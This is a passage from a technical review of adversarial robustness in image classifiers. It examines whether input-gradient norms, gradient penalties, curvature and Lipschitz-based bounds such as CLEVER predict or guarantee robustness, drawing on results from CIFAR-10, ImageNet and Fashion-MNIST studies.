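Qin and colleagues' bound still applies if the maximum is taken over the permitted replacements instead of a continuous range. The local linearity error may then be much larger than the gradient term, in which case the gradient norm is a poor guide to how far the loss can change. The gradient can at most rank candidates to test, and sensitivity has to be measured by recomputing the true loss with the new token in place. Replacing several tokens adds more error, because each replacement changes the gradient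 at the other positions.

Recomputing the loss only for the word replacements that the linear estimate ranks highest gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, since a harmful replacement may rank low. Researchers can check the ranking by computing the true loss for a random sample of replacements and comparing the true and estimated rankings. If the two barely agree, a small gradient at the embeddings is not evidence that the prediction is robust to changes in wording.

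## Do smaller gradients make a model more robust?

A small gradient norm at one image does not rule out an adversarial example nearby, but models with small average norms could still be harder to attack. To test this, some researchers compare the gradient norms and robust accuracies of existing models. Others penalise the gradient during training and check whether robust accuracy rises. The second test gives stronger evidence that the gradient itself affects robustness.

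A study can use a measure to rank images within one model, models of different designs, or training methods applied to one design. The measure may work well for one of these comparisons and badly for another.

### Average norms and vulnerability on CIFAR-10

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found the closest correlation between gradient norm and vulnerability. They trained convolutional networks with the same six-layer design on CIFAR-10, using penalties on the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient, one-step adversarial examples under $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ limits, seven-step PGD, or a penalty on the gradients of the logits. They also varied the strength of each method. When they plotted vulnerability against the average gradient norm, the networks from all the methods fell close to a single curve.

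The relation also held across attacks. For ten networks trained with the $\ell_1$ penalty, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the measurement with FGSM, one-step and iterative $\ell_2$ attacks, and DeepFool. The share of images whose predicted class changed varied considerably between attacks, but under each attack it rose almost linearly with the average gradient norm.

These attacks were limited to 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255, less than a sixth of the usual 8/255. The linear estimate is most accurate for small perturbations, so the experiment tested the gradient norm under favourable conditions.

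The linear estimate can be inaccurate even for smaller perturbations. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues limited perturbations to 0.08% on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 pixels per side, then divided the average rise in loss by the size of the attack. The result, which is the average slope between an image and its adversarial example, was about twice the gradient norm at the image, so the linear estimate missed about half of the rise. However, the slope and the gradient norm stayed roughly proportional, which is enough for a strong correlation.

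Without strong adversarial training, the error on clean test images kept falling throughout training, but after about 50 epochs the cross-entropy on those images began to rise, and gradient norms and vulnerability rose with it. The loss and gradients could have grown because the models became more confident in their mistakes. Growing confidence alone could not explain the higher vulnerability, which is measured by counting changes in the predicted class. Stopping training at the lowest test loss gave networks that were less vulnerable but slightly less accurate.

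All these averages come from test images. On the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, gradients were smaller on training images than on test images, and attacks also raised the loss much less on the training images. A small average gradient over the training set is therefore weak evidence of robustness. The gap could also be a problem for any method that penalises the gradient, since it can do so only at training images.

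### Published ImageNet models

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured the gradients of published models on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. The models included ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and two sizes of Swin, a vision transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches. For each design, they compared an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one. The last two columns of the table divide the images according to whether the model still classified them correctly after ten steps of PGD:

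| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Mean $\ell_1$ norm | Mean if PGD failed | Mean if PGD succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.35% | 0.00% | 3,013 | 0.030 | 3,021 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 63.99% | 34.96% | 56.82 | 11.78 | 86.82 |
| Swin-B | Ordinary | 84.84% | 0.00% | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 76.86% | 56.16% | 37.42 | 10.96 | 75.90 |
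| Swin-L | Ordinary | 86.13% | 0.00% | 2,408 | 285.9 | 2,453 |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 78.53% | 59.56% | 33.73 | 7.08 | 75.64 |

Adversarial training reduced the mean gradient norm by a factor of 53 for ResNet-50 and 104 for Swin-B. This difference is large enough to tell ordinary models from robust ones without running an attack. The norm is less useful for comparing ordinary models with each other, because their norms range from 2,408 to 3,892 but AutoAttack fools all of them on every image.

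Among the three robust models, those with smaller mean gradient norms have higher robust accuracy. But they also misclassify fewer clean images, and misclassified images tend to have larger loss gradients because the softmax barely shrinks them. For the robust ResNet-50, the images on which PGD succeeded account for 92% of the mean norm. Part of the difference in mean norm between the models may therefore be due to clean accuracy.

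The same problem affects the comparison between images within a model. PGD accuracy for the robust ResNet-50 was 39.98%, and the two group averages, 11.78 and 86.82, combine to the overall mean of 56.82 only if the other 60.02% of images all count as PGD successes. Those successes must then include the 36.01% of images that the model misclassified before any attack, so about three fifths of them were ordinary errors. The gap between the averages mixes two effects: correct predictions have smaller loss gradients than wrong ones, and correct predictions with small gradients may be harder to attack. Comparing only images that the model classifies correctly before the attack would remove the first effect.

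### Small gradients on images that are not robust

The ordinary ResNet-50 resisted PGD on 25 of the 10,000 images (0.25%), but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero, so it found an adversarial example for each of them. The mean gradient norm on these 25 images was 0.030, about 100,000 times smaller than on the rest. Judged by either PGD or the gradient norm, they would be the most robust images in the comparison.

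Saturated confidence probably explains the small gradients, although this is an inference from the averages. The loss gradient of a correct prediction shrinks with the total probability assigned to the other classes. If the logits are as sensitive to the input on these images as on the others, a probability of about 0.99999 for the correct class would make the gradient 100,000 times smaller. In a two-class model, a logit margin of only 11.5 produces that probability. The alternative, that the logits themselves are 100,000 times flatter around these 25 images, seems much less plausible in a network not trained for robustness.

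If confidence is saturated, rounding gradients to zero could have stopped PGD, as it did on Atzmon and colleagues' network. The average norm of 0.030 is consistent with this, since it could also come from one image with a norm of 0.75 and 24 with norms of exactly zero. Dividing the logits by a constant and running PGD again would test this explanation.

On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, by contrast, PGD failed on 39.98% of images and AutoAttack on 34.96%, so about seven eighths of the images that resisted PGD also resisted the stronger attack. Their mean norm was 11.78, nearly 400 times the 0.030 of the 25 fragile images. Smaller norms may go with greater robustness within a single model, but no fixed norm threshold would have identified the robust images across both models.

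### How a gradient penalty works

If large gradients cause vulnerability, training a network to have smaller ones should make it more robust. The training objective then has two terms, the usual loss and a multiple of the gradient norm:

$$L(x) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_q .$$

Each update uses double backpropagation, the method of Drucker and Le Cun:

1. Run the network on the image and compute the loss.
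2. Backpropagate to the pixels to obtain the input gradient, and keep a record of the calculation.
3. Compute the norm of this gradient and add it to the loss.
4. Differentiate the sum with respect to the weights, which includes differentiating the calculation in step 2, and update the weights.

Ross and Doshi-Velez used this procedure in 2017 to defend networks against attacks. Finlay and Oberman avoided the second differentiation by estimating the gradient norm from the difference in loss between two nearby points.

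The penalty is closely related to adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of the loss at the original image and the loss at its FGSM example. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues applied the first-order expansion to this average. The worst perturbation of size $\epsilon$ raises the loss by about $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient, so

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[L(x) + L(x+\delta)\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\big[L(x) + L(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_q\big] = L(x) + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_q .$$

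To first order, training on FGSM examples is therefore the same as adding an $\ell_1$ penalty on the input gradient with weight $\epsilon/2$. Likewise, training on $\ell_2$ attacks corresponds to an $\ell_2$ penalty. If training uses only the perturbed image, the weight is $\epsilon$.

In the earlier example of a CIFAR-10 image with a loss of 0.17 and a gradient norm of 30.72, the estimated rise in loss at 8/255 is 0.96, so both methods would minimise an objective of about 0.65. The objectives differ when the loss is curved. In the earlier example with a slope of 1 and a curvature of 20, the penalty accounts for about nine tenths of the rise at a step of 0.01, but only half at a step of 0.1.

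The CIFAR-10 experiment supports the equivalence for small perturbations. The $\ell_1$ penalty and training on one-step $\ell_\infty$ attacks produced almost the same gradient norms, vulnerability and accuracy at matching strengths. The same was true of the $\ell_2$ penalty and training on $\ell_2$ attacks. Training with PGD, which searches for adversarial examples in several steps, gave a similar balance between accuracy and vulnerability, so it had little advantage over penalising the gradient at the 0.5% limit.

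The penalty on logit gradients, known as the cross-Lipschitz regulariser, gave a clearly worse balance at high strengths. It sums the squared gradients of the differences between all pairs of logits, with equal weight for each pair. The loss gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, so penalising it mostly affects images near a decision boundary. This dependence on confidence makes the loss gradient an unreliable measure of distance to the boundary, but it may be useful in a penalty because the penalty then has little effect on images that need no change.

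Because of that dependence, a network can also reduce the penalty on a correctly classified training image by scaling up its logits, which lowers the gradient norm without moving the decision boundary. A smaller norm after training therefore doesn't prove that the penalty made the network more robust. Only an attack unaffected by the scale of the logits can confirm that.

### Results on ImageNet

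Earlier studies of gradient penalties had found limited benefits on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained a much better result with a Swin-B network, which they trained for 100 epochs from an ordinary pretrained model. They minimised

$$0.8\,L(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1 ,$$

with $\epsilon = 4/255$. The division by $\sigma = 0.225$ accounts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. Relative to the loss, the penalty has a weight of 1.5, so to first order this objective corresponds to adversarial training with perturbations of 6/255.

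They compared it with the adversarial training recipe that was then the state of the art, which uses three steps of PGD at 4/255. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for three perturbation sizes:

| Training | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
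| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The gradient penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computation, although the network was not trained on perturbed images. This is strong evidence that reducing the gradient can make a network robust. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients and others that cancel the scale of the logits, so higher confidence alone cannot explain the result. Doubling the number of steps in the gradient-based attacks changed their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Adversarial examples made on the adversarially trained network were also less harmful than direct attacks, leaving the penalised network with 63.59% accuracy, compared with about 54% under 100 steps of PGD on its own gradients.

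The gap between the two methods widened from 0.42 points at 1/255 to 4.54 points at 4/255, as expected from the first-order argument. However, the comparison at the smaller sizes may favor the penalty, because adversarial training at 1/255 or 2/255 might have done better there than training at 4/255. At larger sizes, up to 32/255, the gap under PGD grew further but stayed below 10 points.

Strengthening the penalty by changing the two weights to 0.6 and 1.4 narrowed the gap. Robust accuracy against perturbations of size 4/255 rose to 52.48%, while clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. To first order, these weights correspond to training with perturbations of about 9/255, more than twice the size used in the test.

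On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-18 variant reached 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained with the penalty and 42.05% when trained adversarially. Clean accuracy was higher with the penalty, at 77.74% against 69.81%. But the adversarially trained network is a weak baseline. A ResNet-18 that You and Lee trained with ten-step PGD had 81.53% clean accuracy and 48.33% robust accuracy under the same kind of attack, which is better than the penalty on both measures and almost nine points better on robust accuracy.

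The penalty also changed how the gradient norm relates to mistakes. Nearly all the clean images that the adversarially trained Swin-B misclassified had large gradients, but many of those that the penalised network misclassified had small ones. The softmax shrinks the loss gradient strongly only when the correct class has a high probability, so it cannot explain the small gradients at these errors. Around many of them, the logits must respond weakly to the input, or their responses must cancel. A small loss gradient is therefore weaker evidence of a correct prediction in the penalised network than in the adversarially trained one.

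### Why the activation function matters

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of the improvement over earlier studies to the activation function, because Swin uses the smooth GELU and many earlier networks used ReLU. To test this, they took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GELU or with SiLU, which is Swish with $\alpha = 1$. The replacement reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they retrained each version for three epochs, including the one with ReLU. They then trained copies of each for 50 epochs with the gradient penalty or with adversarial training, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 4/255:

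| Activation | Clean, penalty | Robust, penalty | Clean, adversarial | Robust, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

With the penalty, changing from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points. With adversarial training, it made a difference of one point.

The penalty needs a smooth activation function because training has to differentiate the input gradient, which jumps at the kink of a ReLU. A single unit with output $a\max(0, vx+b)$ has gradient $av$ with respect to $x$ when it is on and zero when it is off. Lowering $b$ far enough would switch the unit off and remove its contribution to the input gradient, but the derivative of $av$ with respect to $b$ is zero, so the penalty's gradient does not push $b$ down. With a smooth activation, the slope changes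 gradually with $b$, so the penalty can adjust $b$. Adversarial training avoids the problem because it differentiates only the loss.

The ReLU network did not become robust, and it also lost most of its clean accuracy. Training with the penalty failed, so the experiment does not show that a ReLU network with small gradients would be vulnerable. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also used ReLU networks, and their penalty worked as well as adversarial training, but against perturbations about a third of the size.

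The gradient norm changes drastically at the start of training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even smooth networks failed if the initial learning rate was high or if the optimiser did not adapt the step size for each weight, as Adam does. They suggest this may have contributed to the disappointing results of earlier studies.

The small advantage of smooth activations in adversarial training is less certain. In Yu, Su and Zhu's CIFAR-10 experiments, Swish with $\alpha = 1$ was 3.3 points less robust than ReLU, whereas here it was 1.8 points more robust. The result reversed between two studies that used different datasets, networks and starting points, so smoothness alone does not determine the outcome.

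### Loss and curvature along the attack direction

The penalised and adversarially trained Swin-B networks differ by 4.5 points in robust accuracy, but the usual measures at the image itself hardly distinguish them. The table gives averages over ImageNet validation images. Normalised curvature is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian divided by the $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient:

| Measure | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Adversarial |
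|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 | 0.00% | 51.58% | 56.12% |
| $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient | 28.7 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Largest absolute Hessian eigenvalue | About 1,000,000 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Normalised curvature | About 10,000 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Linearity error between random points | 0.00355 | 0.0000186 | 0.0000082 |

The penalty reduced curvature as well as slope, although the objective contains only the slope. In both robust networks, the gradient norm is about 90 times smaller than in the ordinary network, and the Hessian is about a million times smaller. The two robust networks have the same average gradient norm to two decimal places, and the adversarially trained one has slightly higher normalised curvature. These averages give no reason to expect the two to differ in robustness.

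The measure in the last row does differ between the networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues drew pairs of random points within the perturbation limit and compared the loss at a point between them with the value on a straight line between the losses at the pair. The average squared error was less than half as large in the adversarially trained network. This measure uses random points, whereas Qin and colleagues' local linearity error searches for the worst one, but both cover a region around the image.

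The difference was clearer in the direction of an attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on 1,000 images and measured the loss, the gradient norm and the normalised curvature along the straight line from each image to its adversarial example. The adversarially trained network had the higher loss very close to the image, but the penalised network's loss was higher further out. There, the penalised network's gradient norm also grew faster, and its curvature rose sharply a short distance from the image. In both networks, the loss and gradient norm increased considerably along the line.

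If the gradient points in the most curved direction, even a normalised curvature of about 2.15 makes the second-order term equal the linear term after a step of length 2/2.15, or about 0.93. An attack that changes every value of an ImageNet photograph by 4/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of about 6 on the 0–1 pixel scale, so curvature along the gradient could outweigh the slope long before the attack reaches its limit.

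One remedy is to penalise the gradient at points other than the original image. Ten more epochs with the penalty applied at images with added Gaussian noise raised robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%. Penalising the gradient at adversarial examples gave 56.49%, slightly above adversarial training. But that network started from the adversarially trained one and was trained for only one more epoch, so nearly all of its robustness came from the earlier adversarial training.

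### The direction of the gradient

Adversarial training also changes where in the image the gradients are large. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared each network's gradients with the edges in the image, which they located by measuring how much neighbouring pixels differ. In the ordinary Swin-B, gradients tended to be larger in smooth areas, with a correlation of −0.44 between the logarithms of gradient size and edge strength. In both robust networks, they tended to be larger at the edges, with a correlation of 0.57.

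To find out whether this pattern contributes to robustness, they trained a network to align the gradient of a likely class's logit with the edges. The objective used cosine similarity, which depends only on the gradient's direction. The network's accuracy was 35.02% under AutoAttack and 76.80% on clean images. A network can therefore become robust without being explicitly trained to reduce the gradient norm. However, training for alignment may have reduced the norm as a side effect, so the result doesn't show that direction matters independently of the norm.

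Two similar objectives failed. Training did not converge when the objective was to align the loss gradient with the edges. When the objective was to align the absolute value of the logit gradient with them, the network learned a gradient whose sign alternated rapidly between pixels. This met the objective but did not make the network robust.

The adversarially trained network also had unusually small gradients in the green colour channel, but doubling the penalty on that channel lowered robust accuracy slightly, from 51.66% to 51.38%. Training for a property that distinguishes robust networks may therefore not improve robustness.

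### The Fisher norm across designs and datasets

Several studies ask whether a geometric measure other than the gradient norm predicts robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report a strong correlation between vulnerability and their measure, the largest eigenvalue of the input Fisher matrix. They tested it on 500 images at a time, using 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 and Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW). For four network designs on CIFAR-10, the results were:

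| Network | Mean Fisher eigenvalue | CW success rate | PGD success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.18 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG-16 | 0.09 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

The eigenvalue correctly ranks VGG-16 as the least vulnerable network, but it ranks ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, as less sensitive than ResNet-18, although both attacks succeed more often on the transformer. The rank correlation between the eigenvalue and the attack success rate is 0.8 for CW and 0.4 for PGD. With only four networks, a random ranking would agree at least as well one time in six for CW and three times in eight for PGD.

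The average reciprocal eigenvalue ranks the networks in the same order as CW. However, it is 97,686 for VGG-16 and 125 for ResNet-18, even though PGD still fools VGG-16 on more than half of the images. Such a large average must come from images whose eigenvalues are nearly zero. The eigenvalue shrinks as confidence approaches 1, so these images could have saturated predictions like those of the ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

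The comparison of training methods is also less convincing than it first appears. Training a ResNet-18 on CW examples lowered its mean eigenvalue by 66% and the success rate of CW by 68%. Zhang and colleagues point out that these reductions are close, but percentage changes in an eigenvalue and in a success rate are not on a common scale. The network also remained highly vulnerable despite its lower mean eigenvalue, since PGD still succeeded on 86.67% of images.

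The measure was even less reliable across datasets. A ResNet-18 had a mean eigenvalue of 5.95 on chest X-rays, 1.11 on ImageNet and 0.73 on CIFAR-100, but CW succeeded on 37%, 95% and 62% of images respectively. The chest X-rays had by far the highest eigenvalue, yet they were the hardest to attack with CW. Zhang and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the variety of images in ImageNet. The datasets also differ in their number of classes and typical margins, and an eigenvalue measured at the image cannot account for the distance to the decision boundary.

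### Straight paths through a network

Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, studied a different kind of curvature, which concerns a network's internal representation and involves neither the loss nor its Hessian. They showed networks short videos and recorded the values in a hidden layer for each frame, which trace a path as the video plays. If $v_t$ is the change in these values from one frame to the next, the curvature of the path is the average angle between $v_t$ and $v_{t+1}$, which is zero for a straight path. Earlier experiments had suggested that human vision straightens the paths of natural videos.

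The study compares training methods and designs. Adversarially trained image classifiers had straighter paths than ordinary ones. Among ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, those with straighter paths also had higher accuracy under attack. These accuracies may be too high because the attack was APGD with the cross-entropy loss, which can greatly overstate robustness.

The relation between straightness and robustness did not hold in other networks. Adversarial training only slightly straightened the paths of networks that divide an image into labelled regions, and those paths were still more curved than those of the raw pixels. Earlier work had found that VOneNet, which begins with fixed filters modelled on the brain's visual cortex, was more robust than a standard convolutional network. But its paths became much more curved in the later layers, even after Harrington and colleagues switched off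 the random noise that the network adds to its early layers. They conclude that the straight paths come from adversarial training and not from robustness itself. Straightness may therefore reveal how a classifier was trained without indicating how robust it is.

### Measurements along the path of an attack

A third approach records what happens at every step of PGD. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained a small convolutional network in three ways on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 28 by 28 grey images of clothing. One version had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with $\ell_\infty$ limits of 0.1 and 0.2. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with three random starts. The last column gives the cosine similarity between successive gradients at the first step of an attack limited to 0.1, where a value near 1 means that the direction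 barely changes:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% | – |
| Adversarial, limit 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% | 0.758 |
| Adversarial, limit 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% | 0.198 |

On 3,000 correctly classified images, the average loss of the two adversarially trained versions rose in almost the same way during an attack limited to 0.1, and differed by only 0.052 at the last step. Their robust accuracies at that limit differed by only 2.3 points, so similar loss curves went with similar robustness when the perturbation size was the same. Durgule concludes that the loss curve does not reliably indicate robustness, but does so by comparing these curves with robust accuracies at 0.2, which differ by 60 points.

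The gradient directions are better evidence for the claim in the paper's title. At a limit of 0.1, the two versions were about equally robust, but successive gradients were closely aligned in one and nearly perpendicular in the other. So robustness did not require a stable gradient direction, at least in this network.

Durgule found that the number of steps before the prediction changed separated the three versions most clearly. This measure is close to robust accuracy by construction, because if the prediction for an image is unchanged after all 20 steps, that run of the attack failed on it. The step count describes how quickly an attack succeeds, but it cannot replace the attack.

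Neither the loss curve nor the gradient norm, when measured within one perturbation limit, shows how steeply the loss rises beyond it. The version trained at 0.1 looked almost as robust as the other within that distance, but lost nearly all its accuracy when the limit doubled.

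## Safe-radius estimates from gradients, and masked gradients

The gradient at an image gives the slope only at that point, so the margin could still drop steeply a short distance away. A limit on the slope throughout a neighbourhood gives a safe radius. If the margin is 3 and falls by at most 20 per unit of distance anywhere nearby, no perturbation shorter than 0.15 can bring it to zero. The steepest slope of a function within a region is its local Lipschitz constant. This constant is very hard to compute for a deep network, and an estimate based on sampled gradients can be wrong for the same reasons that gradient-based attacks fail.

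### A guarantee from the steepest slope

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, turned this idea into a theorem. Let $c$ be the predicted class, and let $h_k = z_c - z_k$ be the difference between its logit and that of class $k$. Let $G_k(R)$ be the largest value of $\|\nabla_x h_k\|_q$ at any point within a distance $R$ of the image, where the distance uses the $\ell_p$ norm and $q$ gives the dual norm. The prediction then stays the same under every perturbation shorter than

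$$\alpha = \max_{R>0}\;\min\left\{\min_{k\neq c}\frac{h_k(x)}{G_k(R)},\; R\right\}.$$

The proof follows one logit difference along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$, where $\delta$ is no longer than $R$:

1. The total change in $h_k$ is the integral of its slope along the line, $\int_0^1 \nabla h_k(x+t\delta)^{\top}\delta\,dt$.
2. At each point on the line, the slope is no steeper than $\|\nabla h_k\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p$, by the definition of the dual norm.
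3. The whole line lies inside the ball, so the gradient norm never exceeds $G_k(R)$, and $h_k$ falls by at most $G_k(R)\,\|\delta\|_p$.
4. For class $k$ to overtake class $c$, $h_k$ must fall all the way to zero, which requires $\|\delta\|_p \ge h_k(x)/G_k(R)$.

The argument applies only to perturbations inside the ball, so the guarantee cannot exceed $R$. Every choice of $R$ gives a valid guarantee, and the outer maximum is the largest of these.

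In the earlier example of a two-class model with a margin of $3 - 50t^2$ at distance $t$ from the image, the gradient at the image was zero and the one-point estimate of the safe radius was infinite. The gradient norm at distance $t$ is $100t$, so its maximum within a radius $R$ is $100R$:

| Radius $R$ | Largest gradient norm | Margin divided by this norm | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
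| 0.1 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.173 | 17.3 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| 0.245 | 24.5 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The best guarantee is 0.173, about 70% of the true safe radius of 0.245. The guarantee can't exceed the ball's radius, but too large a ball lowers it by including steep slopes too far away to matter.

The formula resembles DeepFool's one-step estimate but uses the largest gradient norm instead of the norm at the image. Neither depends on the scale of the logits. For a linear classifier, the two are equal and the guarantee is exact.

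Networks with ReLU units have no gradient at their kinks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) extended the theorem to these networks by using the slope in each direction instead. In the earlier example, where a unit switches on at a distance of 0.05, the one-point estimate was 30 but the true distance was about 0.15. The steepest slope is 30.1, so if no other direction is steeper, the theorem guarantees a distance of about 0.1.

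The steepest slope over the whole input space also gives a valid guarantee, but usually a poor one. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them. These sharp changes determine the global slope limit, even for images far from them. In their experiments, the local slope limits were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

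### Bounds based on the loss

Finlay and Oberman applied the same reasoning to a loss. Let $\ell_0$ be a value such that the model is always correct when the loss is lower, and let $M$ be the largest norm of the loss gradient over all inputs. An image with loss $L(x)$ below $\ell_0$ is then safe within a distance of

$$\frac{\ell_0 - L(x)}{M}.$$

For the negative of the margin, $\ell_0$ is 0. For cross-entropy it is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Their other bound replaces the global maximum with the gradient at the image and a correction for nonlinearity. No perturbation of size up to $\epsilon$ causes an error if

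$$\frac{\ell_0 - L(x) - \omega(\epsilon)}{\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_q} \ge \epsilon,$$

where $\omega(\epsilon)$ is their one-sided version of the local linearity error. If the curvature is the same everywhere, this condition gives the same distance as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' lower bound.

The bound that uses $M$ also shows why shrinking the gradient is not enough. In the earlier rescaling example, with a linear margin of 2, the boundary is at a distance of $2/G$ for every scale $s$ of the logits. The bound for cross-entropy, however, changes with $s$:

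| $s$ | Gap below 0.693 | Largest gradient norm $M$ | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.1$G$ | 0.95/$G$ |
| 1 | 0.566 | $G$ | 0.57/$G$ |
| 10 | 0.693 | 10$G$ | 0.07/$G$ |

When $s$ rises from 1 to 10, the gradient at this image almost vanishes, but the guarantee weakens because gradients elsewhere grow. In this example, the bound approaches zero only for large $s$. For small $s$, the gap in the loss and the largest gradient shrink together, and the bound approaches $1/G$. Finlay and Oberman argue that the bound approaches zero for both large and small $s$. Their practical conclusion still holds, since a smaller gradient gives no protection if the gap shrinks with it.

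### Why the maximum is hard to find

The theorem requires the largest gradient norm over a ball with as many dimensions as the image has input values. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so testing two values per pixel would take about $10^{236}$ gradient evaluations. Gradient ascent on the gradient norm might stop at a local maximum, and any value below the true maximum gives a radius larger than the theorem guarantees.

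An upper limit on the gradient norm avoids this problem. If the limit is too high, the guaranteed radius is smaller but still valid. Hein and Andriushchenko derived such a limit for networks with one hidden layer and softplus units. Moving the image by at most $R$ changes a unit's input by at most $R$ times the norm of its weights, which limits the unit's slope over the whole ball. Combining these limits for all units gives a limit on the gradient of each logit difference. This combined limit is usually too high because there may be no single point in the ball where every unit reaches its extreme slope. With more layers, the calculation has to treat almost every path through the network separately, so the amount of computation grows rapidly.

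Exact verification is also slow. Weng and colleagues note in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that checking one input on a network of a few hundred units can take several hours. Finlay and Oberman note that $M$ and $\omega(\epsilon)$ can be calculated exactly only for the simplest networks. They estimated both by sampling, so they describe the resulting distances as heuristic.

### CLEVER

CLEVER, short for Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for Network Robustness, estimates the largest gradient norm from random samples. Weng and colleagues designed it to work on ImageNet networks and to be independent of any attack. For one image and one target class $k$, the procedure is as follows:

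1. Choose a radius $R$. Weng and colleagues used 5.
2. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball of radius $R$ around the image, and compute the gradient norm of $h_k$ at each by backpropagation.
3. Keep only the largest of these 1,024 norms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 500 such maxima.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima, and take its upper end point $\hat a$ as the estimate of the largest gradient norm in the ball.
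6. Divide $h_k(x)$ by $\hat a$. The score is this ratio or $R$, whichever is smaller.

If the logit difference is 2 and the fitted end point is 20, the score is 0.1. The score for a change to any class is the smallest of the scores for the individual target classes. Each target takes 512,000 gradient evaluations, far more than most attacks use.

The fifth step relies on extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many independent samples. As the number of samples grows, the distribution of the suitably rescaled maximum can approach only three families, if it settles at all. Gradient norms with an upper limit call for a family with a finite end point, and only the reverse Weibull has one:

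$$P(Y \le y) = \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{\hat a - y}{b}\right)^{\kappa}\right\}, \qquad y < \hat a.$$

Here $b$ and $\kappa$ set the spread and the shape. For nearly all the images that Weng and colleagues examined, a goodness-of-fit test did not reject this distribution. This supports the choice of family, but the test compares the fitted distribution only with the sampled maxima, so it cannot check an end point beyond all of them. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of methods for estimating Lipschitz constants, still presents CLEVER on the same theoretical basis.

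A useful score should be below the size of every adversarial example, but not so low that it is meaningless. The table compares the average untargeted score with the average $\ell_2$ distance that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed:

| Network | Distance found by the attack | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.500 | 0.721 |
| MNIST, convolutional with defensive distillation | 1.548 | 0.865 |
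| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with defensive distillation | 0.285 | 0.130 |

The scores were below the attack distances, and both increased after distillation. Scores for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations were much further below the attack distances. For the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the score was 0.002, while the best attack needed 0.018. Such a gap could mean that a better attack exists, as Weng and colleagues suggest, or that the bound is loose, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

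When the attack aimed at a chosen class, some average scores were above the attack's average distance, which contradicts the bound and means that the score was too high for at least some images. For the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer and the second most likely class as the target, the average score was 0.599 and the average distance was 0.262. For an MNIST network with a capped version of ReLU, the average score was above the average distance for all three kinds of target, including 3.312 against 2.349 for the least likely class.

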